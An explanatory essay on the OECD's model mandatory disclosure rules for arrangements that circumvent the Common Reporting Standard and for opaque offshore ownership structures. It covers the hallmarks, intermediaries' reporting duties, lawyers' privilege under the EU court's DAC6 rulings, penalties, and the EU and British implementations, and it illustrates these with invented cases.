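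The OECD borrowed the method from rules against ordinary tax avoidance. The United States began to require disclosure of tax shelters in the 1980s, according to Noked and Marcone (2023), and several other countries followed. In 2015 the OECD's BEPS Action 12 report recommended how to design such rules. In its Bari Declaration of 13 May 2017, the G7 (2017) asked the OECD to consider the same approach for arrangements that circumvent the CRS and for structures that hide the owners of assets. The OECD consulted on a draft until January 2018, as Tax Journal reported. Its tax committee approved the final text on 8 March, and the OECD (2018) announced it the next day.

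The OECD's Committee on Fiscal Affairs did not make the 2018 disclosure rules a minimum standard, so each country can decide whether to adopt them. The Tax Justice Network liked how broad the rules were but doubted that tax havens would enforce them.

In a set of questions and answers, *Mandatory Disclosure Rules for Addressing CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2023), the OECD gives two reasons to expect tax evaders' helpers to report themselves. First, investigations after the Panama Papers leak showed that evasion schemes usually involve several regulated firms, which are likely to obey a reporting duty. Second, the OECD cites research suggesting that many rich people would rather use complicated structures that comply with every formal rule than leave income off a tax return.

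The OECD's *Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for Addressing CRS Avoidance Arrangements* contains the rules and a commentary on them. The rules cover CRS avoidance arrangements, which keep account information from the country that should receive it, and opaque offshore structures, which hide who owns a company or trust. A legal arrangement may still have to be disclosed. The rules don't change what banks have to report.

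### Designed, marketed or having the effect

Rule 1.1 defines a CRS avoidance arrangement. The word "arrangement" includes any agreement, plan or understanding, whether or not a court would enforce it, and every step that puts it into effect. The rule covers an arrangement if it is reasonable to conclude that at least one of these is true:

- its purpose is to circumvent the CRS
- somebody markets it as a way to circumvent the CRS
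- it has the effect of circumventing the CRS

Exploiting a gap, such as a country that has no CRS legislation, counts in the same way.

An arrangement circumvents the CRS if it undermines the standard's purpose by preventing accurate information from reaching a country where the customer is tax resident. The OECD includes the exchange agreements between tax authorities in its definition of CRS legislation. The French woman's bank did report her account to the Cayman authorities, but her arrangement still counts because the French authorities received no information about the account.

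The marketing test also covers schemes that don't work. If an adviser misreads the law and sells an insurance policy as "CRS-proof", he has marketed a CRS avoidance arrangement, even if the insurer reports the policy like any other. Disclosure is still useful in such cases because the tax authority learns of an adviser who sells such products and perhaps of clients who wanted one.

Marketing here means using the lack of reporting to promote or sell something. A lawyer who tells a client whether an account is reportable isn't marketing, but anyone who later uses that opinion to sell an investment is doing so. A product can also become an avoidance arrangement when an adviser recommends it as a way to escape the CRS, even if the company that issued it did not intend that use.

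"Reasonable to conclude" is an objective standard, based on what a reasonable professional adviser would conclude with a full understanding of the arrangement's terms and consequences and of how people design, sell and use it. A tax authority can therefore infer the arrangement's purpose from the facts, whatever the people involved privately intended. For example, if a customer moves her savings to a country outside the CRS every December and brings them back every January, so that her old bank reports a year-end balance of zero, her adviser can't avoid disclosure by saying that he had interest rates in mind.

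Whether an adviser must report an arrangement that meets this definition also depends on the adviser's role and knowledge.

### The seven hallmarks

Rule 1.1 also lists seven hallmarks, which are features of known avoidance arrangements. The OECD drew them from the experience of tax authorities and from tips to its disclosure facility. All the examples in the table except the one for (d) come from the OECD's commentary.

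| Hallmark | What the arrangement does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Uses a product that works like a financial account but legally isn't one | Some kinds of e-money in place of a bank deposit |
| (b) | Moves an account or its contents to an institution that does not report, or to a country that does not exchange data with every country where the customer is tax resident | A transfer to a country that has not adopted the CRS |
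| (c) | Turns a reportable account into a non-reportable one, or moves money to one | Splitting a balance to stay under $250,000 |
| (d) | Turns a financial institution into one that does not report, or into one resident in a country that does not exchange the data | A family investment company moves abroad |
| (e) | Undermines or exploits the bank's checks on who the customer is or where the customer is tax resident | Using one country's tax residence certificate to hide tax residence in another |
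| (f) | Lets a company count as active, or lets an investor avoid being a controlling person | Replacing a trust with a company so that the bank no longer reports the beneficiaries |
| (g) | Classifies a payment as one that nobody has to report | A trust pays a beneficiary's bills |

The list of hallmarks is not exhaustive, since the general test is meant to cover schemes nobody has thought of yet. An arrangement that matches a hallmark must also meet the general test, which the rule repeats after the last hallmark. The commentary is less clear about this, because it calls (b) to (d) a "bright-line test" that an investment manager can apply at the moment of a transfer. It is easy to see that money has gone to a country outside the CRS, but someone still has to judge whether the transfer circumvents the standard.

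#### Products, places and balances

Besides e-money, hallmark (a) can cover derivatives, such as a contract that pays an investor whatever a portfolio of shares would have earned, without the investor having the shares in an account. The amended CRS has since closed part of this gap by including certain e-money products and indirect investments in crypto-assets, according to BDO's *Tax information exchange*. Where the new rules apply, such products are reportable accounts rather than substitutes for them.

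Because of the word "every" in hallmark (b), an arrangement can match it even if one of the taxpayer's countries of residence still receives a report. If Ines were tax resident in both Spain and Italy, moving her savings to a country that sends data to Spain but not to Italy would match the hallmark.

In the 2014 text of the CRS, the $250,000 threshold under (c) applies only to accounts that companies and other entities already had when their country adopted the standard. Banks need not review such an account if it holds no more than $250,000. Suppose a company had $400,000 at one bank and $10,000 at another, unrelated bank. If it moved $180,000 to the second bank before the first review, the balances would be $220,000 and $190,000, and neither bank would need to review the company's account. The French woman could not do this, because there is no such threshold for accounts that people hold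 in their own names.

Hallmark (d) concerns the institution rather than the account. Some investment companies and trusts count as financial institutions and have to report their investors. If the managers of a family investment company move it to a country that does not exchange data with the family's home country, the reports stop, even though the family still has the same investments.

#### Who the customer is and where they live

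Hallmark (e) matters most for purchased passports and certificates. It covers using a genuine tax residence certificate to hide another tax residence, as the French woman could with her Cypriot one, and promoting certificates for that purpose. Merely helping a client get a certificate generally creates no duty to report, unless the helper could be expected to know that someone had sold it as a way to avoid the CRS.

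Neither the hallmark nor its commentary mentions passports, but the same reasoning applies to them. The OECD also includes creating documents or other signs of residence to mislead a bank. The French woman's rented flat and electricity bill in St Lucia fit this description quite well.

The same hallmark covers arrangements that hide the customer's identity. In the OECD's example, a trust names a charity as its only beneficiary when it opens a bank account. The intended beneficiaries later replace the charity, and nobody tells the bank. An ordinary trust with foreign beneficiaries is different, because the bank can ask for the trust deed, which names them.

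Hallmark (f) depends on how the CRS treats companies that aren't financial institutions. If such a company is passive, which usually means that its income comes mainly from investments, the bank must identify its controlling persons and report the account if any of them is reportable, as HMRC explains. If the company is active, such as a bakery, the bank doesn't have to identify them. An investment company that passes itself off as active can therefore keep its owner's name out of the report.

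The OECD was particularly concerned about promoters who sell companies from a certain country with the claim that they are automatically active. It also had in mind "back-to-back" investments, in which a company invests on behalf of someone who stays hidden. Replacing a trust with a company can also avoid reporting, because all the beneficiaries of a trust can count as controlling persons, while a shareholder generally has to own more than a certain share of a company or control it in some other way. An ordinary business such as a bakery is not disclosable unless some part of the arrangement is there to obtain the active status or to defeat the bank's checks.

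Hallmark (g) covers payments. If a trust pays €40,000 to a beneficiary, that payment may appear in a CRS report. If the trust instead pays the money to her daughter's school and records it as an expense, she is just as well off, but the report may show nothing. Loading the money onto a prepaid card can have the same result. The hallmark applies even if the label given to the payment has no legal force and the payment was reportable all along.

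### Why buying an apartment is not covered

Many ordinary transactions reduce what banks report. If someone takes €300,000 out of a foreign savings account and buys an apartment, the money is no longer reported, because the CRS does not cover real estate. Rule 1.1 therefore does not treat an arrangement as circumvention merely because it results in non-reporting, provided it is reasonable to conclude that this doesn't undermine the policy behind the CRS. The OECD gives the apartment as an example and explains that it did not want to use the disclosure rules to revisit clear choices it had made when it designed the standard.

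Similarly, the CRS exempts certain pension products because they carry little risk of evasion, so moving savings into one is normally fine. But the exemption protects only people who use it for its purpose. If a promoter sold a "pension" that let customers deposit €5 million and withdraw it whenever they liked, the promoter would be using the exemption to offer an unreported bank account.

Britain takes its definitions from the OECD's rules, according to HMRC's *Introduction to Mandatory Disclosure Rules (MDR)*, and British guidance adds some examples. *The continuing march towards transparency* (2023), an article by the law firm Taylor Wessing, reports that HMRC would not require disclosure if a British resident used money in a French account to buy a house in France. Advisers may also simplify a trust to make its CRS reporting easier, as long as later reports reflect the economic reality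 and who really controls the trust. But helping a client move money to a country that does not send data to the client's home country may have to be disclosed.

The limit is sensible, since tax authorities could do little with a report of every house purchase, but it also leaves a legal gap for evaders. Noked and Marcone note that the CRS does not cover assets such as real estate, precious metals and collectibles, and that the disclosure rules do not cover abusive tax schemes that involve neither CRS avoidance nor an opaque structure. An evader who empties a foreign account and buys gold bars in her own name would probably fall outside both sets of rules. The commentary mentions only real estate, but the same reasoning seems to apply to gold. The evader's home country might still find the account in CRS reports from earlier years.

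### Moving an account to the United States

Hallmark (b) would seem to cover Surak's "US solution" of opening an account in the United States, because that country has not adopted the CRS. But under the commentary, moving an account there does not have the effect of circumventing the CRS if the US authorities exchange the account information with the customer's country of tax residence under a Model 1A FATCA agreement. Under this type of agreement, the United States sends some account data to the other country in return for the data it receives.

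The Tax Justice Network objected that the United States offers partial reciprocity at best and shares no information about the people behind companies. It saw a contradiction in the OECD writing 47 pages of rules against hiding owners and then accepting a transfer that hides them.

That criticism is right about the American data but may be too harsh on the OECD's wording. The exception requires the US authorities to exchange the account information as well as have an agreement to do so. If the French woman moved her savings to a New York bank in her own name, and the United States told France about the account, the exception would apply. If she put them in the name of a Delaware company, and France was told nothing about its owner, it would be hard to argue that France had received the information about her account. But the commentary does not specify how much information the United States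 has to send, so an adviser who didn't want to disclose the arrangement could argue that any exchange is enough.

A customer from a country without a Model 1A agreement can't rely on the exception. The exception also applies only to the effect test, so an adviser who advertises American accounts as a way to avoid the CRS could still meet the marketing test.

### Opaque offshore structures

The apartment owner in the earlier example bought in her own name. Suppose she had used a Panamanian company whose shareholder on paper was somebody else. Buying real estate still wouldn't circumvent the CRS, but Rule 1.2 could cover the company. This rule applies to what the OECD calls a passive offshore vehicle (a company, trust or similar entity) if someone owns or controls it through an opaque structure. An opaque structure hides a beneficial owner, the real person who ultimately owns or controls the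 vehicle. The rule does not require any avoidance of the CRS, so it also covers vehicles that hold houses, yachts or paintings.

#### Passive

An entity is passive unless it carries on a substantive economic activity, supported by "adequate staff, equipment, assets and premises", in the country where it is established or tax resident. Some combination of these four must belong directly to the entity's own activity. The OECD gives the example of a company in one country that invoices a related company for work that a contractor does in another country. The company has income and paperwork, but no employees or premises from which anyone does the work, so it is passive. An entity that rents an office and hires a receptionist only to escape the definition is still passive.

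This test is different from the one in hallmark (f), which decides whether a bank must look for a company's controlling persons.

#### Offshore

A vehicle is offshore if it is incorporated, resident, managed, controlled or established outside the country where at least one of its beneficial owners lives. This prevents a promoter from adding one local owner to a foreign company and calling it domestic.

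Because the rule is this strict, an ordinary family trust becomes offshore if a single beneficiary lives in another country. However, the OECD doesn't require a lawyer who set up a trust to reconsider the matter just because he hears that a beneficiary has since emigrated. He must do so if he provides further services to the trust.

#### Opaque

Most passive offshore vehicles are not disclosable. A structure is covered if it has the purpose or effect of preventing others from accurately identifying a beneficial owner, or of making the owner appear not to be one. As with CRS avoidance arrangements, a structure is also covered if it is marketed as having that effect. The owner's name doesn't have to be public for a structure to fall outside the rules. According to Taylor Wessing, the test in Britain is whether the tax authorities or law enforcement can reasonably identify the owner. A trust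 is also not opaque merely because its deed describes the beneficiaries as a group, such as "my grandchildren", or allows the trustees to add more.

A common way to hide an owner is to use a nominee, who holds shares for someone else. Nominees are legal and often harmless. For example, stockbrokers hold large companies' shares for their customers this way. The OECD's hallmark applies only if the nominee relationship or the identity of the person behind the nominee is undisclosed.

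Control can also be informal. For example, a lawyer who is the trustee of a trust may habitually do what a client tells him, although the trust deed gives the client no role. The client then controls the trust, but anyone who reads the deed will think the lawyer does.

Another technique uses an option, which is a right to buy something at a fixed price. Suppose a man gives a company €3 million to buy a villa, and in return gets the right to buy everything the company owns for one euro. He isn't a shareholder or a director, so a search of the company register wouldn't show his name. But he can take the villa whenever he likes, so the company is worth almost nothing to its shareholders. The OECD regards someone with such an option as having ultimate control.

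Rule 1.2 also lists ways for the hidden owner to get at the money without appearing as an owner, such as prepaid cards and interest-free loans. The remaining examples concern companies and trusts from countries that don't require anyone to keep accurate records of who owns or controls them. This gap in the country's law must apply to the particular company or trust in the structure, and the country's general reputation is not enough.

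#### Institutional investors

Pension funds and insurers own many companies that have no staff and are based in another country, often to hold a single office building. The definition of a passive offshore vehicle excludes institutional investors and entities that they wholly own, to keep these companies out of the reports. Institutional investors include regulated banks, insurers, investment funds and pension funds, companies whose shares trade regularly on a stock market, and government bodies.

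A company in which a private investor holds even 1 per cent is not "wholly" owned by institutional investors, so the exclusion doesn't cover it, although the company would still have to be opaque before anyone had to disclose it. Small shareholders in widely held companies aren't a concern, because they generally own too little to count as beneficial owners. The exclusion applies only to Rule 1.2, so being an institutional investor doesn't protect a bank that markets an account as a way around the CRS.

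### Four invented cases

These cases assume that the country concerned has adopted the OECD's definitions unchanged.

A firm offers St Lucian citizenship to Germans and promises that their banks will "report to St Lucia, not to Berlin". The promise makes this a CRS avoidance arrangement, even if no bank is deceived. It also matches hallmark (e), since the plan is to mislead the bank about where the customer is tax resident. If the firm promised only visa-free travel, the sale alone would not be covered. A client who later used the passport to deceive a bank would create an avoidance arrangement, but the firm might not know about it. Cases are more difficult when the website advertises the beaches and a salesman mentions the banks on the telephone. The call is marketing too, but a tax authority would have trouble proving what was said.

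An estate agent in Lisbon who advertises apartments to foreigners with the slogan "Property is CRS-free" may have to disclose on a literal reading of the marketing test. The slogan is true, and buying an apartment does not undermine the policy of the CRS. But the limit at the end of Rule 1.1 refers only to arrangements that have the effect of circumventing the standard, and the agent is using the lack of reporting to sell, so a cautious agent would change the slogan. He probably doesn't have to disclose, however, because the OECD defines circumvention itself as undermining the policy, and an apartment that doesn't do so can't be marketed as circumvention.

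An English family trust owns some shares and a house, and its beneficiaries are two brothers in Leeds and their sister in Toronto. The trust is passive, and it counts as offshore because the sister lives abroad. It isn't opaque, because the deed names all three beneficiaries and the trustees have given the bank a copy, so nobody has to disclose it. Disclosure would be required if the trustees secretly took instructions from an uncle in Monaco.

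Paul, who is tax resident in Belgium, keeps a €4 million painting in a Geneva warehouse. A Panamanian company with no staff owns the painting, and Paul's cousin owns the company on paper but has privately agreed to do what Paul says. There is no bank account, so there is nothing to report under the CRS and no CRS avoidance. The company is still an opaque offshore structure, because it is a passive foreign company that conceals Paul's control. If Paul had bought the painting in his own name, he would have had nothing to disclose under these rules, although the Belgian tax authority might have known as little about it.

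## Who must disclose, when, and what lawyers may withhold

Paul's painting company is an opaque offshore structure, but that alone doesn't oblige anyone to report it. The duty to report falls first on the people who helped him, such as a lawyer who drafted Paul's agreement with his cousin or a firm that runs the Panamanian company. Paul has to report the company himself only if the rules don't apply to his helpers or if they are bound to secrecy.

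### Promoters and service providers

Rule 1.3 of the OECD's *Model Mandatory Disclosure Rules for CRS Avoidance Arrangements and Opaque Offshore Structures* (2018) divides these helpers, known as intermediaries, into promoters and service providers. A promoter designs or markets an arrangement. Designing it means adding the features that defeat CRS reporting or hide the owner. A service provider gives advice or practical help with designing, marketing, implementing or organising the arrangement.

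Whether someone must disclose a scheme depends on their role in it, not their profession. The OECD's 2015 recommendations on ordinary tax avoidance covered only people who work on the tax side of a scheme. That would have been too narrow for CRS avoidance, because an investment adviser can help a client hide an account without giving tax advice. If employees do the work, their employer has to report it and pays any penalty for failing to.

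The definition of a promoter contains no test of knowledge, presumably because promoters know what they are selling. A service provider has to report only if it "could reasonably be expected to know" that it is helping with a CRS avoidance arrangement or an opaque offshore structure. This depends on two things:

- the facts that the service provider actually knows or has readily available, including anything in the customer's file
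- the expertise that the service normally requires

Service providers don't have to ask more questions than their business or other regulations already require. An accountant who keeps the books of Paul's company and has a copy of the cousin's agreement on file should realise that Paul controls the company, and can't escape the duty to disclose by leaving the agreement unread. A firm that only files the company's annual return and has never heard of Paul has nothing to report.

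This is fair to honest firms, but it also favours firms that prefer not to know. A company administrator can choose to ask its clients for no more than the anti-money-laundering rules require.

### Why most banks and certificate agents have nothing to report

A bank that transfers money or holds securities for a customer helps implement whatever the customer is doing. The OECD nevertheless expects routine banking to fall outside the rules, because the bank typically sees too little of the scheme. The bank can't be expected to know which countries exchange CRS data with each other at any given time. It should know whether the countries it regularly deals with have adopted the CRS, so a Swiss bank that often sends money to New York can't claim to think that the United States has adopted it. But a single transfer to New York rarely shows why the customer wants the money there.

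The exception covers only the bank's routine work. If a private banker recommends the New York account because nobody will report it, the banker is marketing an avoidance arrangement and the bank is a promoter.

The OECD reasons similarly about company accounts. A bank may see that a company's owners live abroad, but would probably not know whether the company is passive or whose ownership it hides. This reasoning is rather generous to banks, since the CRS already requires them to find out whether a company is active or passive, although by a different test. By contrast, a firm that forms companies has to report if it sets up one after another at the same post box for a customer it knows sells them as a way to hide owners.

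An agent who helps a client get a tax residence certificate is also exempt, unless he could be expected to know that someone had marketed the certificate as a way to avoid the CRS. Suppose an agent in Cyprus fills in the application for the French woman. He has to report if she brings a brochure promising that her bank will report "only to Cyprus", but not if she just says that she likes the climate.

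It is less clear whether an agent must disclose when the client thought of the trick herself and told him about it. The commentary says that service providers include anyone who helps a user enter an arrangement knowing that it avoids the CRS, although the passage on certificates mentions only marketing and might seem to let the agent stay silent. The broader definition agrees better with Rule 1.3, which depends on what the helper could know about the arrangement and does not require anyone to have marketed it.

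### Which country gets the report, and when

An intermediary has to report to a country if it has one of three links to it under Rule 2.1:

- it offers the arrangement or provides the service through a branch there
- it is resident there or has its place of management there
- it is incorporated there or established under that country's law

These links are meant to give the tax authority enough power over the intermediary to enforce the duty. Selling to customers in a country does not count as a link, so a promoter who visits Madrid to sell a scheme has no duty to report to Spain unless he also has one of the three links.

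An intermediary has 30 days to disclose an arrangement. For a promoter, the 30 days start when he makes the arrangement available, meaning that he has settled its main features and communicated them to a client or potential user. He may not have any customers yet. This early report is supposed to warn the tax authority about a new scheme while there is still time to change the law. For a service provider, the 30 days start when he provides the service, and by then there is usually a client to name.

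The report must identify the intermediary, its clients, the actual users or hidden owners, and any other intermediaries, with their addresses, countries of tax residence and tax numbers. It must also explain how the arrangement works and where the intermediary has offered it. The list in Rule 2.3 does not include the amount of money involved, although the description should cover the underlying investment.

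Intermediaries only have to report information that they know or have in their possession or control. People who merely attend a promoter's presentation aren't clients, so the promoter does not report their names unless they ask for his services or tell him they want to go ahead. If a bank pays a lawyer to design a product that isn't reportable under the Common Reporting Standard, the lawyer names the bank as the client. When the bank sells the product to its customers, it becomes an intermediary itself and has to name them in its own report.

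Because many people can have the same duty to report, a tax authority could receive the same information several times. Rule 2.5 therefore excuses an intermediary to the extent that it has documents proving that someone has already given the information to that authority. A promoter who has already reported a scheme and then sells it to a new customer only has to add the customer. An intermediary with links to two countries can sometimes report to just one of them, if that country has similar rules and can exchange information with every country where the scheme's user lives.

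### Schemes from before the rules

By 29 October 2014 more than 90 jurisdictions had promised to adopt the CRS, but the first national laws did not take effect until 2016. Anyone who wanted to get around the standard had over a year to prepare. Rule 2.7 therefore requires promoters to report CRS avoidance arrangements that clients put into effect on or after 29 October 2014, even if the promoters are no longer involved. They must report within 180 days of the rules taking effect. A promoter is excused if he can document that the account held less than $1 million immediately before the scheme began.

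The Tax Justice Network wanted to abolish this threshold and extend disclosure back to July 2014, when the OECD published the CRS. The threshold probably makes little difference to golden passports. In the earlier calculation, a $100,000 passport was worth buying only for someone with about $1.5 million in the bank, even with the price spread over ten years. But the $2,000 Emirati permit could be worth buying for someone with about $300,000, so the threshold might leave a promoter of such permits with very little to report.

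The look-back is also becoming less practical every year. In 2023 the OECD accepted that countries adopting the rules late might have to shorten it, because firms may no longer have the records and the time limits for collecting the tax may have passed.

### What happens when the adviser doesn't have to report

Rule 2.4 lets lawyers withhold confidential information about a client if national law protects it. The exemption is no wider than the one that already applies when a foreign tax authority requests information under a tax treaty. It covers only confidential client information, so a lawyer who designs a scheme and advertises it before he has any clients should still have to report the design. A lawyer who withholds information must tell the client in writing, within the usual 30 days, that the client may have to report it instead.

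Rule 2.6 requires the client to disclose the scheme himself if the intermediary has no link to the client's country or relies on professional secrecy. The client has 30 days from the first step of the scheme to tell his own tax authority what he knows. Without this rule, a client could keep the scheme secret by hiring a lawyer or a foreign adviser.

A client does not have to disclose information that an intermediary has already reported to a country with similar rules, provided the intermediary has given him proof. The OECD generally expects intermediaries to give clients a copy of their reports for this purpose. An evader who receives a copy also learns that the authorities know about him, and may then declare the account or move it.

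On a literal reading, the fallback has two gaps. If all the client's advisers are in his own country and fail to report as required, he has no duty to report in their place, because they are neither out of reach nor bound to secrecy. The rule also seems to apply only where there was an adviser, so it is doubtful whether it covers someone who devised the whole scheme alone.

The client doesn't have to report if his country's protection against self-incrimination would limit the disclosure. How much this matters depends on national law, but the exemption is most likely to help a client who has already committed a crime by hiding the income, since one who has done nothing illegal can't claim it.

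### One scheme in four countries

The people in this example and the laws of their countries are invented. Singapore, Jersey and Canada have adopted the model rules unchanged and exchange the reports with each other. The Seychelles has not adopted them.

A wealth adviser in Singapore sells a plan to hide who owns a bank account. The client's savings go into a Seychelles company run by a local administrator. On paper, the company belongs to one of the administrator's employees, who has secretly agreed to follow the client's instructions. The company's bank, also in the Seychelles, believes the employee is the owner and so sees no foreigner to report. Thomas, who lives in Vancouver, buys the plan, and a lawyer in Jersey drafts the secret agreement for him.

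| Who | What happens in 2026 | Deadline | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, Singapore | Presents the finished plan to 20 people in Vancouver on 2 March | 1 April | How the plan works and that it is on offer in Canada |
| Adviser, Singapore | Starts work for Thomas on 4 May | 3 June | Thomas, and the other helpers the adviser knows of |
| Lawyer, Jersey | Sends Thomas the draft agreement on 11 May | 10 June | Nothing that professional secrecy protects; Thomas gets a written notice |
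| Administrator, Seychelles | Forms the company on 1 June, the first step of the scheme | None | No report |
| Thomas, Canada | Becomes the user on 1 June | 1 July | Whatever he knows, unless he has proof that the adviser reported it |

If everyone follows the rules, Singapore sends Canada Thomas's name and a description of the scheme within weeks. Canada would not get this from the CRS, because the bank would report nothing about him.

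The 19 other people at the presentation remain unknown unless they also sign up. The lawyer knows the exact terms of the secret agreement and may not reveal them. The administrator has the best evidence of who controls the money but no duty to hand it over. It would have to report to Jersey if it had provided the service through a branch there. The bank has nothing to report, because it opened an ordinary account and believed what the administrator told it.

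So if the adviser in Singapore doesn't file, the only person with a duty to tell Canada about the scheme is Thomas, who bought it to keep Canada from finding out.

### The EU court's rulings on lawyers

In the European Union, lawyers have fought over the same problem under DAC6, a 2018 directive that requires advisers to disclose cross-border tax schemes. DAC6 is broader than the OECD's model, but it too covers arrangements that may affect the automatic exchange of information or the identification of owners. Member states may exempt advisers bound by professional secrecy. Originally, DAC6 required an exempt adviser to notify any other intermediaries that they had to report or, if there were none, to notify the taxpayer.

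Belgian lawyers' organisations challenged this duty, and in December 2022 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Orde van Vlaamse Balies and Others* that it violated the right to confidential communication with a lawyer. A lawyer who notifies an accountant, for example, reveals that the client has consulted her and that she thinks the scheme is reportable. The accountant would then have to give her name to the tax authority.

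The court accepted that fighting tax avoidance could justify some limits on secrecy, but found this one unnecessary. The other intermediaries have their own duty to report, and they can't assume that the lawyer has done it, because they are excused only if they can prove that an earlier report was made. The lawyer still has to notify her client. The European Commission argued that tax authorities needed the lawyer's name to check whether she was entitled to claim secrecy. The court replied that the purpose of DAC6 was to obtain information about tax schemes, not to supervise lawyers.

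The ruling brought the EU closer to the OECD's rules, which already required lawyers only to notify the client. But the CJEU went further than the OECD by saying that a client who reports in the lawyer's place cannot be made to reveal that he consulted a lawyer. The OECD's model requires the client's report to name the other intermediaries he knows of, who could include the lawyer. An EU country that copied this requirement word for word would probably conflict with the ruling.

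In July 2024 the court rejected a broader attack on DAC6. According to its press release, *Combating aggressive tax planning* (2024), the directive's terms are precise enough and the reporting duty is a proportionate interference with privacy. The court also limited its 2022 ruling to lawyers in the strict sense, which excludes other professionals even if national law allows them to represent clients in court. *Legal Professional Privilege under DAC6 in the Wake of Recent ECJ Judgements* (Vlasceanu, 2024) lists tax consultants, accountants and notaries among those excluded.

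A third ruling, in September 2024, concerned a request for information rather than a disclosure report. Spain had asked Luxembourg about a Spanish company, and Luxembourg fined a law firm that refused to hand over its files on the client. Luxembourg's law denied secrecy to tax advice unless disclosure would expose the client to criminal prosecution. Vlasceanu reports that the court found this exception far too narrow. Governments can therefore restrict lawyers' secrecy in exceptional situations, but cannot remove it from nearly all of tax law.

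The Tax Justice Network proposes that secrecy cover only a client's defence in legal proceedings, so that a lawyer who plans a client's taxes would have to report like anyone else. This would be difficult to carry out in the EU, because the EU court explicitly protects legal advice too. The Network has a more modest proposal for countries where lawyers' secrecy is absolute. Lawyers there would report only that they had provided an avoidance scheme and how much money it kept out of CRS reports, without naming the client. In the example, the Jersey authorities would learn the size of the scheme the lawyer had helped with, but not Thomas's name or the terms of the secret agreement.

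The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 67/2025* (2025) applied the July 2024 ruling and dismissed the remaining complaints against the Flemish version of DAC6. The EU has also amended the directive so that, since January 2026, lawyers who claim secrecy no longer have to notify intermediaries who aren't their clients.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (June 2026) would simplify DAC6. *The DAC Recast Directive*, a summary by the law firm A&L Goodbody, says that the secrecy exemption would apply only to people who practise under a recognised lawyer's title. Intermediaries would have 90 days to report instead of 30, starting from the scheme's first binding step. *The Recast Directive on Administrative Cooperation*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, says that the extra time should make the reports more complete.

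It would also delay the reports. Under that timetable, the Singapore adviser's first report would be due on 30 August instead of 1 April, and the adviser would file no report on a scheme that nobody had yet bought, so the tax authority would lose the early warning. The proposal is not yet law. The Irish government, which chairs the negotiations, hopes for a political agreement by the end of 2026, but Matheson's *The DAC Recast* calls that ambitious.

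### Do the rules depend on the good faith of evaders?

The Tax Justice Network supported the OECD's rules but thought them "far too dependent on good faith by rogue intermediaries and taxpayers". A promoter who sells secrecy is unlikely to report his own clients. The OECD is relying on the regulated firms that usually also take part in the arrangement. Each of them must name the promoter, so a dishonest promoter can't be sure that they will all keep quiet.

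Suppose a scheme has three helpers, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of filing a report. The chance that at least one of them files is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. If only one of the three has a duty to report, that chance falls to 50 per cent.

The OECD is probably right that regulated firms are involved, but its own exemptions remove many of them from the calculation. In Thomas's case, the bank is regulated but knows too little, the lawyer is bound to secrecy, and the administrator is in a country without the disclosure rules. That leaves the adviser, whose good faith was in doubt from the start. Promoters also choose whom they work with, so the helpers' decisions aren't independent. A promoter who expects one administrator to file can look for another where the rules don't apply.

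According to the OECD, some rich people prefer to follow every formal rule. They may well give up a scheme once they learn that somebody has to report it. The reporting duty wouldn't deter the French woman, who lied to her bank about where she lives and would hardly hesitate to not file another form.

The rules should therefore work best against schemes that large, reputable firms design and sell, and much less well against small promoters who pick their partners carefully. The Network largely agrees about large firms. It expects the rules to have some deterrent effect, especially on big institutions that don't want to close as Mossack Fonseca, the law firm at the centre of the Panama Papers, did after the leak.

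To reach the others, the Network proposed protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, which would give a clerk at the Seychelles administrator a reason to come forward. It also proposed requiring every intermediary and taxpayer to file a report, even if only to declare that they have nothing to disclose. An adviser who stays silent now can claim that he didn't recognise the scheme as reportable, which would be harder to argue if he had signed a false declaration. The drawback is that a great many people with nothing to disclose would have to file a form each year so that a few false declarations could be caught.

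### What silence should cost

The OECD doesn't expect a user who is hiding an account to disclose it. The duty exists so that, if the authorities discover the scheme, he faces a further penalty on top of the tax and the penalties for not declaring the income.

For intermediaries, the commentary suggests a fixed fine or, if greater, a percentage of their fees that is high enough to remove any financial reason for silence. How high that is depends on how often silent intermediaries get caught, which the commentary doesn't discuss. If reporting the scheme would cost the promoter the sale, silence pays as long as

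q × P < F

where F is the fee, P is the penalty and q is the probability that the tax authority finds out. With a fee of $50,000 and a one-in-five chance of discovery, the penalty has to be at least $250,000, or five times the fee. A fine equal to the fee would be enough only if the authority caught everybody.

Countries can also charge a penalty for each day of delay, as Britain and Ireland did under their older disclosure rules, or bar an intermediary from regulated work. A ban may deter a law firm more than a fine, but it does little to deter a promoter who has no licence. The Tax Justice Network wanted such sanctions to be compulsory, while the OECD left the choice to each country.

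Another option is to publish the names of those who failed to report. The OECD thinks this may be appropriate only if a court or tribunal has found, or the person has admitted, that the scheme was used to intentionally evade tax. A country can also give itself more time to assess the tax when nobody disclosed the scheme. With that extra time, Canada could still claim the tax for 2026 if it discovered Thomas's company in 2036.

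## Where the disclosure rules became law and what they have produced

In the example, Canada would learn of Thomas's scheme because Singapore had adopted the OECD's disclosure rules. In reality, Singapore, Switzerland, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates appear not to have adopted them. The United States has no equivalent duty to disclose ways around the CRS. A promoter in any of these five places can therefore sell such a plan without reporting it, unless a branch or other link brings him under another country's rules.

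### The European and British versions

The EU is the largest group of countries with such rules. It included them in DAC6, the directive at issue in the rulings on lawyers. DAC6 has five categories of hallmarks, A to E. Most of them concern company tax planning, such as payments between related companies, but category D follows the OECD's model. Hallmark D1 covers arrangements that may undermine the automatic exchange of account information, and D2 covers chains of ownership that hide the real owner behind foreign entities without a substantive business. For some other hallmarks, an adviser has to report an arrangement only if a tax advantage is one of its main benefits, but category D has no such condition.

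D1 is narrower than the OECD's model rules in that it has no separate marketing test. An adviser who sells a "CRS-proof" insurance policy that the insurer reports anyway would have to disclose it under the OECD's rules, but under D1 he could argue that the policy has no effect on reporting.

Britain applied DAC6 too, but at the end of 2020 it dropped every category except D. In March 2023 it replaced that category with regulations that, according to HMRC, implement the OECD's rules. Every report under these regulations therefore concerns a CRS avoidance arrangement or an opaque structure, whereas EU totals also include company tax planning.

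| | OECD model | DAC6 | British regulations of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest schemes covered | 29 October 2014, for promoters of CRS avoidance arrangements | 25 June 2018 | 25 June 2018 |
| Deadline for new schemes | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Penalties | Suggests a fixed fine or a share of the adviser's fees, whichever is greater | Each member state sets its own | One-off penalties, and daily ones for serious failures |

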